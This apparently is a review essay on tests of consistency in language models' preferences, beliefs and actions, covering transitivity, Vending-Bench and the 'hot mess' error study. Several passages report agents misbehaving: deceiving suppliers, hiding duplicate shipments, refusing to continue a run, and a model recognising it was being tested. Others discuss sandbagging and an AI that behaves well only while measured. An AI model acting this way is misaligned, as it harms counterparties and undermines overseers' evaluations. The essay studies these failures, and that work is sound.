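Transitivity is a rule about fixed preferences, as *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) points out, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. An occasional circle may therefore be a slip and not a contradiction. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z but follows this ranking only 60 percent of the time on each pair. If we ask about each pair once, the probability of a circle is

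0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

This is almost the same as for coin flips, even though the model has a perfectly transitive ranking. If it followed the ranking 99 percent of the time, the probability would be about 1 percent. Some of the drop in the number of circles that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore come from larger models answering more decisively. Decisiveness can't explain all of it, because a decisive model with no ranking would still produce circles a quarter of the time.

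Evaluators need a standard that allows for some randomness, and several are in use. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines weak stochastic transitivity, under which a model that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must also choose x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices. A mixture standard allows the model to have several transitive rankings and to draw one at random for each answer. These standards can disagree about the same answers:

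| x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the third row, every ranking the model draws must put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z, but the model chooses z over x half the time. The last row resembles the company board, where each member had a transitive ranking but the majority votes formed a cycle. A model that draws on conflicting rankings can show the same pattern.

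*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether the circles in language models' choices are just noise around a single ranking. If the noise is the same for every option, strong stochastic transitivity should hold, but the study rejected it in nearly all cases. That doesn't rule out the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their model allows some outcomes to have noisier values than others. Suppose x and y have steady values of 2 and 1, while z has a value that averages 0 with a variance of 4. The agent almost always chooses x over y, but chooses x over z only about 84 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages form a single ranking.

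### Rankings of moral wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied several of these standards to moral choices. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly, which avoided sampling error.

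Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weak standard, 13 met the mixture standard, and only 8 followed a single ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90 percent standard in 6.

Passing in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. If a coin flip decided which principle was favored in each pair, about one set in 416 would form a ranking. Many sets can fail even with a circle rate below 1 percent, because seven principles form 35 groups of three and a single circular group makes the whole set fail. If each group had an independent 1 percent chance of being circular, about 30 percent of sets would fail.

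The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok went from ranking physical harm worst of the seven wrongs to ranking it second from last. A person who asks only once will get the ranking produced by the order they used.

Averaging hid these reversals. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models met both the weak and the mixture standards, including Google's Gemini, which had not met the mixture standard in any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, but only for the same two outcomes, whereas Wasson and colleagues combined different descriptions as well. Averaging over order alone can still hide the effect of position. If a model chooses x 95 percent of the time when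 x comes first and 15 percent of the time when it comes second, the average of 55 percent looks like a slight preference for x, even though position affects the choice far more than the option does.

Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning because they needed the probability of the first word. Models that reason before answering might give more stable rankings.

### Making an outcome better

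A set of utilities that fits a model's choices over one list of outcomes may not predict its choices when an outcome changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, such as from a poor generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders and asked models to compare every version with the same 30 other outcomes, repeating each question 20 times.

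A model should choose a better version over the same alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. It passes if the number of times it chooses each version never falls as the versions on the ladder improve. For example, 2, 4, 7, 10, 11, 15 and 18 choices out of 20 would pass, while 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 would fail because of the drop from 10 to 9. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent, ranging from 10.1 percent for a model without chat training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

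When Ajayi and colleagues had models directly compare versions of the same outcome, the models chose the better one between 90.8 and 99.4 percent of the time. The failures occurred when the models compared these versions with something else.

However, many of these failures may not be circles. A model that chooses a good generator over a kayak 90 percent of the time, and an excellent generator over the kayak 80 percent of the time, fails the ladder test but still prefers both generators to the kayak. Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose one side nearly every time, so some of the drops probably reverse a preference, but the pass rate does not distinguish these reversals from smaller drops.

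The measure can also be too lenient. A model that never chooses any version on the ladder passes, because its count never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of ladders with a statistically detectable upward trend, at 58 percent. It may have been right to ignore the improvements where the alternative was much better, but in those cases passing is weak evidence of consistency. The same model family also wrote the ladders, which may have helped Opus 4.6.

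Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that consistency grows with model size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized Mini version did better than the full model. Reasoning usually helped, though not always:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
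| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The researchers also found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

### Consistent rankings with unstable strengths

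Researchers can vary the options precisely when the choices are between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with a stated expected return and risk. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they swapped the options to correct for position.

Eleven of the models had transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. All twelve always favored a portfolio with a higher expected return and a lower risk than the other. This test is easy, because the question states both numbers and the models only have to compare them. It also doesn't quite test dominance, since a portfolio with a higher expected return can still do worse in some states of the world.

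The models did much worse when a change should have made no difference. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both A and B, most models strongly favored one letter. GPT-4o's score implies that it put more than 99 percent of its probability on one letter. This preference is harmless when the options are identical, but it can determine the choice when they are nearly equal.

Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. For a single comparison, a score of 0.920 means the odds changed by about 17 percent, and 0.122 means they changed about fifteenfold. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. Fitting utilities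 to choice probabilities relies on the strength as well as the order.

### Questions with a correct answer

None of these studies needs an answer key. *STEER*, an earlier benchmark by Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024), instead gave every question exactly one correct answer. It listed 64 elements of rational decision-making, from addition to bargaining between several agents, and tested 14 models, all now obsolete, on 49 of them. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, fell to the level of guessing on the harder questions about games.

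Many of the items require knowledge, mostly of mathematics. One asks which job has the higher expected salary, one paying $82,500 or one paying $75,000 with a 50 percent chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second is worth $85,000 on average, so a model that multiplies incorrectly can get the answer wrong however consistent its preferences are. Items on Bayes' rule and on finding equilibria in games also require mathematical skill. The item on the gambler's fallacy requires the true belief that a run of heads does not make tails more likely on the next toss.

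Other items concern only consistency, such as transitivity, keeping the same preference between two options when a third appears, and being willing to pay as much for an object as one would accept to sell it. But a question about transitivity can have a single correct answer only if it supplies the first two preferences, such as A over B and B over C. Such a question tests whether a model can apply the rule to preferences it is given, and a model could do this perfectly even if its own choices were intransitive.

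Some of the answers also depend on a choice of values. Raman and colleagues treat each extra dollar as equally valuable, as a simple reference point and not as the right standard for every situation. By this standard, an agent should prefer a 50 percent chance of $110 to a certain $50, but an agent that dislikes risk can choose the $50 without being inconsistent. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested disliked risk, so they could lose marks on a benchmark of this kind for a consistent preference.

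The benchmark hardly tests knowledge of actual circumstances, because the questions supply the payoffs and probabilities. A high score therefore shows that a model can calculate the best choice when given correct information, but not that it would find that information itself.

### What zero violations would leave open

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using representation theorems to measure consistency, and possibly to train models for it. An evaluator can give a model invented choice problems, check whether its choices satisfy a theorem's axioms, and measure how far they are from satisfying them.

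For stated probabilities, the measure is the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to the claim not being supported scores 0.15. For choices under uncertainty, Andrews uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It is roughly a counterpart to Savage's theorem that applies to a finite set of purchases instead of preferences over every possible act.

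A perfect score on that test would still be almost no evidence that the model's beliefs are true. Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on two kinds of ticket, one paying $1 if there is a flood this year and the other paying $1 if there is not. If its utility is the logarithm of its money, it should spend a share of its budget on each ticket equal to the probability it gives that outcome, whatever the prices. An agent that gives a flood a probability of 0.9 spends $90 on flood tickets, and one that gives it 0.1 spends $10. Each agent spends the same amounts at every price, so neither ever violates the axioms.

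If floods come one year in ten and every ticket costs $1, the first agent collects $18 a year on average and the second collects $82. Both have a penalty of zero, so training on the penalty does nothing to improve the first agent. Andrews acknowledges that the beliefs and utilities of a fully consistent model "could be terrible", and recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other tests.

Current models would not get a perfect score. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, which became much less common when models reasoned for longer. He found no study that applied Echenique and Saito's test to a language model, although some researchers have elicited probabilities alongside choices.

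### Whether the scores predict harmful action

None of these studies shows that a model with more consistent preferences is more likely to do something harmful. Most of them record only answers to hypothetical questions, not actions.

Mazeika and colleagues come closest to linking preferences with behavior. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities they had fitted. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the utilities help predict answers to another kind of question, but the models only stated their choices and did not act on them.

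Their results on dangerous preferences were mixed. Larger models, which were also more consistent, were more opposed to having their values changed. But they also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which they gained coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. The researchers note that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

Later studies give more reason to doubt that a model's measured preferences predict its actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models passed checks for transitivity, but the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared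 preferences from standard questionnaires with those inferred from strategic games. One preference was strong in every model's questionnaire answers but much weaker in the games.

High consistency is also too common to be much of a warning sign by itself. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, a model with little ability to act on its own, made more consistent budget choices than human subjects. To find out whether consistency predicts harm, researchers would have to measure it in many models and give the same models real opportunities to cause harm. They would also have to compare models of similar capability, because more capable models may be better at both choosing consistently and carrying out harmful plans.

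## Two measures called coherence: business profit and scattered errors

Most transitivity tests record what a model says it would choose. Two other measures, also called "coherence", record how agents perform on tasks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) scores an agent's net worth after it runs a simulated business. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's errors vary across repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that chooses inconsistently and an agent with false beliefs can get the same score on either measure.

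### Running a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. They define long-term coherence as the ability to carry out tasks over long periods. They made each part of the job easy so that failures would come from the job's length.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers, orders goods by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent stands in for a human worker, filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices when told to. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, product variety, weather, season and day of the week. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

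The original score was net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. The one person who tried the task ended with $844.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their bank balance. Suppliers may now cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the top score.

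### A delivery that had not arrived

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in the original benchmark lasted about 18 simulated days, and Backlund and Petersson published excerpts from it. The agent acted on a series of false beliefs:

| What the agent believed | What was true | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Its order had arrived | The order was still on its way | Told the second agent to fill the machine, which failed |
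| The business would fail after ten days without sales | It would fail after ten days of unpaid fees | Looked for a support team that did not exist and sent urgent emails to executives |
| It had closed the business | The business was still open | Reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft |
| There was no business left to run | The business was still open, with most of the $500 left | Refused to continue, and eventually stopped replying |

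Most of these actions make some sense given the beliefs that accompany them. If the goods have arrived, the agent should fill the machine. Waiting another day would actually have cost $2 out of more than $470, but an agent that expects to fail within 24 hours has to act sooner. If a business has closed, further charges to its account are improper, and its manager has good reason to stop working.

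The false beliefs do not explain all of the agent's behavior. Reporting a loss of $2 a day to the FBI is excessive even if someone is stealing the money. In one of its last messages, the agent declares the business "metaphysically impossible", which would not help it achieve anything, whatever it believed.

The agent also failed to correct its beliefs when it could easily have done so. According to Backlund and Petersson, most failures in the benchmark begin when a supplier's email gives an expected delivery date and the agent assumes on the morning of that day that the goods have already arrived, although they may come later. Checking the inventory again would have shown whether they had. The continuing fee was also evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it as a crime. These are failures to learn from evidence, and an agent can make them even if its preferences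 are transitive.

Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made the same mistake about a delivery and gave up. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that the delivery email had come after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It then got the machine filled and started making sales. Correcting the belief seems to have been enough to restore sensible behavior.

Other runs failed in ways that a false belief explains less well. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. It threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Even a supplier who had cheated it could not have met a one-second deadline. OpenAI's o3-mini sensibly decided to move on to the next day, but it typed the name of the tool it needed instead of using it. It then failed to use its tools for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

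### What profit leaves out

All of these failures lower the score, so the score alone does not show which ones occurred. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes the same criticism of final-outcome measures in general. Its related-work survey lists benchmarks that also rate separate skills or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

An agent that keeps its business going can still score low for several reasons. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o mini sold 473 items on average, against 344 for the human, but ended with $582 because it set its prices too low. It may have underestimated what customers would pay or prioritized sales over profit. Its prices could have been perfectly consistent in either case.

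Accurate beliefs do not guarantee a high score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a run of Vending-Bench 2 by Claude Fable 5.2, which realised that it was in a test and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, and was largely right, since Andon Labs had designed both into the benchmark. But the agent bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

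The agent was instructed to maximise the simulated bank balance, so knowing that the business was simulated gave it no reason to order less, but expecting suppliers to cheat did, because a small order limits the loss. The agent's rank does not show whether its small orders were a consistent response to a risk it exaggerated or whether it let the irrelevant fact of the simulation affect its choices.

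A high score is not evidence of good conduct either, because an agent that knows exactly what it owes can make more money by hiding it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

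Ranking by profit can also favor models that do very little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models start real businesses and ranks them by profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, so a model that spent nothing would have ranked above it.

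### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who did their research in a fellowship program at Anthropic, ask how capable AI systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To tell these apart, they give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

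Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and approaches 1 as the errors cancel out on average.

Suppose the right answer to a question is A and the other options are B and C. We can write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that always picks B therefore has an error of 2, and all of it is bias.

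A model that picks B half the time and C half the time also has an error of 2. Its average answer is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so its squared bias is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Each answer's squared distance from that average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the variance is 0.5. Even this model's error is three-quarters bias, because it never picks A.

| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
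|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B five times, C five times | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A five times, B five times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate model in the table has the highest error-incoherence. If a model picks the correct answer A with probability p and otherwise picks B, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. On a single question like this, error-incoherence rises as the model is right more often. Over many questions it can fall as the model improves, because the remaining errors may all be on questions the model always gets wrong.

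This example uses the Brier score, which adds up squared differences. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions instead use a formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with both.

### When errors scatter more

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

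Their most robust finding is that errors scatter more on questions that take more reasoning or more actions. This held for every task and every frontier model. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

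*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation for the correlation that does not depend on the models. A long argument can make a case for more of the options than a short one, which may be able to make only one or two look plausible. The correlation would then be real, but it would not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Another result in the hot mess paper also counts against that conclusion, since error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the amount of reasoning allowed.

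The results on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique by LessWrong user RobertM, points out that error-incoherence fell with size in four of five question groups for Google's Gemma 3 family. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

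They also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the survey recorded eleven people's opinions of how well an entity's behavior fits a single fixed utility function, which is closer to choice consistency than to scattered errors.

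Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, its error-incoherence fell. Averaging would not help an agent with a firm false belief, because it would make the same error in all 32 answers.

### Wrong goal or wrong belief

The model that picks B ten times out of ten may believe that B is the right answer, or it may know that A is right and pick B on purpose, for instance to hide how capable it is. Both explanations give an error of 2, a squared bias of 2 and an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues describe bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective", but these measurements don't distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong belief.

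When a model answers a science or general-knowledge question incorrectly, a false belief is usually a more natural explanation than a goal of answering incorrectly. Nothing in these tests suggests that small models have such a goal on chemistry questions, for example. The safety questions come closer to testing goals, but they record a model's descriptions of itself. On one question about disconnection, chosen as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

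The same ambiguity affects the paper's comparison with accidents. The researchers associate bias with misalignment and variance with industrial accidents. But an operator who wants to run a boiler safely will overheat it every day if its gauge reads 20 degrees too low. The operator's goal is right and the result is an industrial accident, yet the error is almost all bias.

Variance is ambiguous too, because an agent's errors can vary while its values stay fixed. Consider again the agent that should run a command only if it puts the probability that the machine is real below 0.1, and suppose the right action is to stop. On half of its attempts the agent estimates 0.05 and runs the command, and on the other half it estimates 0.5 and stops. Its error-incoherence is 50 percent because its beliefs vary, even though its values never change and every choice fits them.

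The paper further divides bias into two gaps, one between a model's average behavior and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. This separates two ways a goal can go wrong, but it doesn't separate goals from beliefs, because a misconception about chemistry and a hidden goal of failing the test both fall into the first gap.

The distinction matters most in an experiment where the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. The paper's description of the smaller models supports this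 objection. They could follow the correct path only for a while before stalling, which produced large errors with little scatter. They had trained on the same examples as the larger models, so the simplest explanation is that they were worse at the task.

One author replied that this distinction confused him, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability could cause one. This is a fair defense of using bias to describe outcomes, but it doesn't justify describing those outcomes as the pursuit of an objective.

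The authors' broader argument relies more on variance. They expect a powerful AI with a fixed wrong goal to fail consistently. If errors on long tasks are mostly scattered, that description fits current models poorly, whatever the cause of the remaining bias. The authors still warn that AI may competently pursue a badly chosen goal that its training rewarded, and they want more research on that problem. They also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, so it provides little evidence about hidden or open-ended goals.

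This argument is reasonable, but it has gaps. One commenter on RobertM's critique observes that a competent agent sometimes has to randomise. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, and a measure that compares moves across games would count this as scatter. RobertM argues that a deceptive AI could give friendly answers as long as anyone was measuring it. The authors classify such an AI as a case of bias, but it would add to the measured bias only once it misbehaved.

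Another gap is that the measure compares separate attempts and does not capture what happens within each one. Suppose an agent does its job properly nine times and on the tenth carries out a harmful plan from beginning to end. Its error-incoherence is 90 percent, the same as for the model that picks A nine times and B once, although it acted purposefully throughout the tenth attempt. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied widely between vending machine runs, but in the worst run the agent held to the same false story for hundreds of messages.

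After the criticism, one of the authors wrote that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract in its conference listing still uses "incoherence". The authors also revised their blog post, which one of them admitted had been sloppy in places.

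Further tests could show why a particular error occurred, which renaming the measure does not. The essay *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of information they were given, agents that never look for information they need, and agents with the wrong values. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides and, as a separate test, prompting the agent to ask for more information before it acts. If either step corrects the behavior, the agent's values were probably fine. Errors that remain after both would suggest wrong values, though the agent might instead disbelieve what it is told. The essay predicts that most errors come from lost information, but its author has not run the tests.

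## Testing beliefs and choices together in medical diagnosis

An agent's profit and the scatter in its errors don't show what it believed. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, first released in February 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured beliefs and choices separately. They described a patient to a language model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition, then described the same patient in a new conversation and asked for a diagnosis. Finally, they tested whether a roughly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have made those diagnoses.

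Asking for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations keeps the stated probability from influencing the diagnosis. Experiments with people have found that stating a belief can change the choice that follows. The drawback is that a model may form a different estimate in each conversation.

### Choosing with some randomness

Like the tests of transitivity, these tests have to allow for random variation in a model's answers. In a random utility model, the agent adds a random amount to the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest total. It usually picks the better action, and it makes mistakes most often when two actions have similar expected utilities.

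Suppose that treating an ill patient is 3 better than leaving the patient untreated, and that treating a healthy patient is 1 worse. If the agent gives illness a probability of p, its expected gain from treating is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. In the most common version, the logit model, it treats the patient with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(4p − 1)).

This comes to 35 percent at p = 0.1, 55 percent at p = 0.3 and 86 percent at p = 0.7.

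Yamin and colleagues use a broader class of agents that includes all random utility models. They do not assume particular utilities, so a model can pass even if it treats a missed disease as much worse than a false alarm, but they assume that the utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, any behavior would pass, because some utility function fits whatever an agent does, as Shah pointed out.

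### What a choice reveals beyond the probability

In the formula above, a patient's symptoms affect treatment only through p. Two patients with the same p must have the same chance of treatment, even if one turns out to be ill and the other healthy. So once we know the stated probability, we should learn nothing more about the true diagnosis from the action. We call this the independence test.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of 200 patients, and 60 of them are in fact ill:

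| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 45 | 35 | 80 | 56% |
| Not treated | 15 | 105 | 120 | 12.5% |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |

The model's stated probability of 30 percent is calibrated, since 30 percent of these patients are ill. But the model treats 75 percent of the ill patients and only 25 percent of the healthy ones. If its choices had depended only on the stated probability, it would have treated about 40 percent of each group. An observer who learns that the model treated a patient should therefore raise the probability of illness from 30 to 56 percent. Using the treatment decision as well as the stated probability would reduce the average squared error of the forecast from 0.21 to 0.164, or by 22 percent.

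The model's choices evidently used information that its stated probability left out, so the model was not acting on the probability it stated. It may have had a higher estimate for some patients and reported 0.3 anyway, or it may have reported its estimates imprecisely, for instance by rounding both 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3.

A third explanation, which involves no hidden estimate, is that the model may be quicker to treat older patients because it rates a missed disease as worse for them. If it also underestimates how much age raises the risk, it will treat ill patients more often than healthy ones at the same stated probability. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that behavior cannot distinguish this from a belief about who is ill, and they choose to count it as a belief.

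The independence test also depends partly on accuracy. If a model's stated probability for every patient equals the true chance of illness given the description, the model passes however it chooses treatments, even at random. Nothing else in the description could improve the forecast, so the model's action can't either. A failure therefore shows that the stated probabilities could have been more accurate. In the table, 0.56 for some patients and 0.125 for the others would have been a better forecast than 0.3 for everyone.

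### Whether choices follow the probability

An agent that acts at random and states random probabilities would also pass the independence test, so a second test checks that choices change with the stated probability. When there are two actions, the share of patients the model treats should not fall as its stated probability of illness rises.

In the study, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Each of these three actions can be scored by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose ruling out the condition scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing it 1. A model that rules out the condition in 80 percent of low-probability cases and defers in the rest averages 0.1 in those cases. If it defers in half of the high-probability cases and diagnoses the condition in the other half, it averages 0.75 there. Yamin and colleagues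 divided the answers into five groups by stated probability and searched for any scores between 0 and 1 that made the average rise from each group to the next.

This search is lenient because it assumes nothing about utilities. A model could pass even if it diagnosed the condition less often as its stated probability of the condition rose, because some set of utilities would describe it as preferring wrong diagnoses.

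A third test checks whether the model states the same probability when only the purpose of the question changes. The researchers asked for each probability again after telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error, which rewards an honest estimate.

They also tested whether the models' beliefs were coherent. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.4 probability of an abnormal heart tracing, and puts the probability of heart disease at 0.5 if the tracing is abnormal and 0.1 if it is normal. Its overall probability of heart disease should then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If it gives 0.4 instead, its probabilities are inconsistent, no matter which of them is most accurate.

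### Results for four models

The four medical settings were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The first two used real patient data, and a pediatric specialist constructed the probabilities for the other two. In each setting, the researchers presented each of 200 cases five times to OpenAI's GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

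| Model | Reduction in forecast error from knowing the action | Typical variation between repeated probabilities | Typical change after naming the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.097 | 0.218 |

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the formal independence test, but by widely varying amounts. Knowing the action reduced forecast error by about 30 percent for Llama on diabetes and by 22 percent for DeepSeek on heart disease, the same as in the example above. For the other three models on fever and diabetes, the reduction was less than 2 percent.

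The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, so the formal test may reject too easily. Each patient appears five times with the same outcome, which can make a chance pattern look stronger than it is. In the forecasting comparison, all five appearances of a patient stayed together when the data were split for training and testing, which guards against this problem.

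Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair as an average, but on heart disease, taking the action into account still reduced forecast error by 10 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

Poor calibration does not explain the failures. When the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies of illness, every combination still failed, and in 15 of 16 the action added more information than before. Better calibration can make a probability a worse account of what the model does because the adjustment can assign one number to patients who previously had slightly different ones, so the action can add more information.

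The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations, and in six more the results were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. The only violation was Llama on fever. Results were weakest for diabetes, where no model showed a clear rise.

Naming the scoring rule changed the probabilities of three models by about as much as asking again did. Llama's probabilities changed far more. The change was largest on diabetes, where its answers typically moved by 0.25, compared with a variation of 0.04 between repeated answers.

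The language models' errors on belief coherence, or how well their probabilities fit together, were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently best. Models that did well on tests of whether their actions matched their beliefs did not necessarily do well on coherence, so the two appear to be separate skills.

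### What a pass would leave open

Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about utilities, the first two tests cover everything this kind of data can reveal about a stated belief. If a model passes both, some near-rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would have produced the same data.

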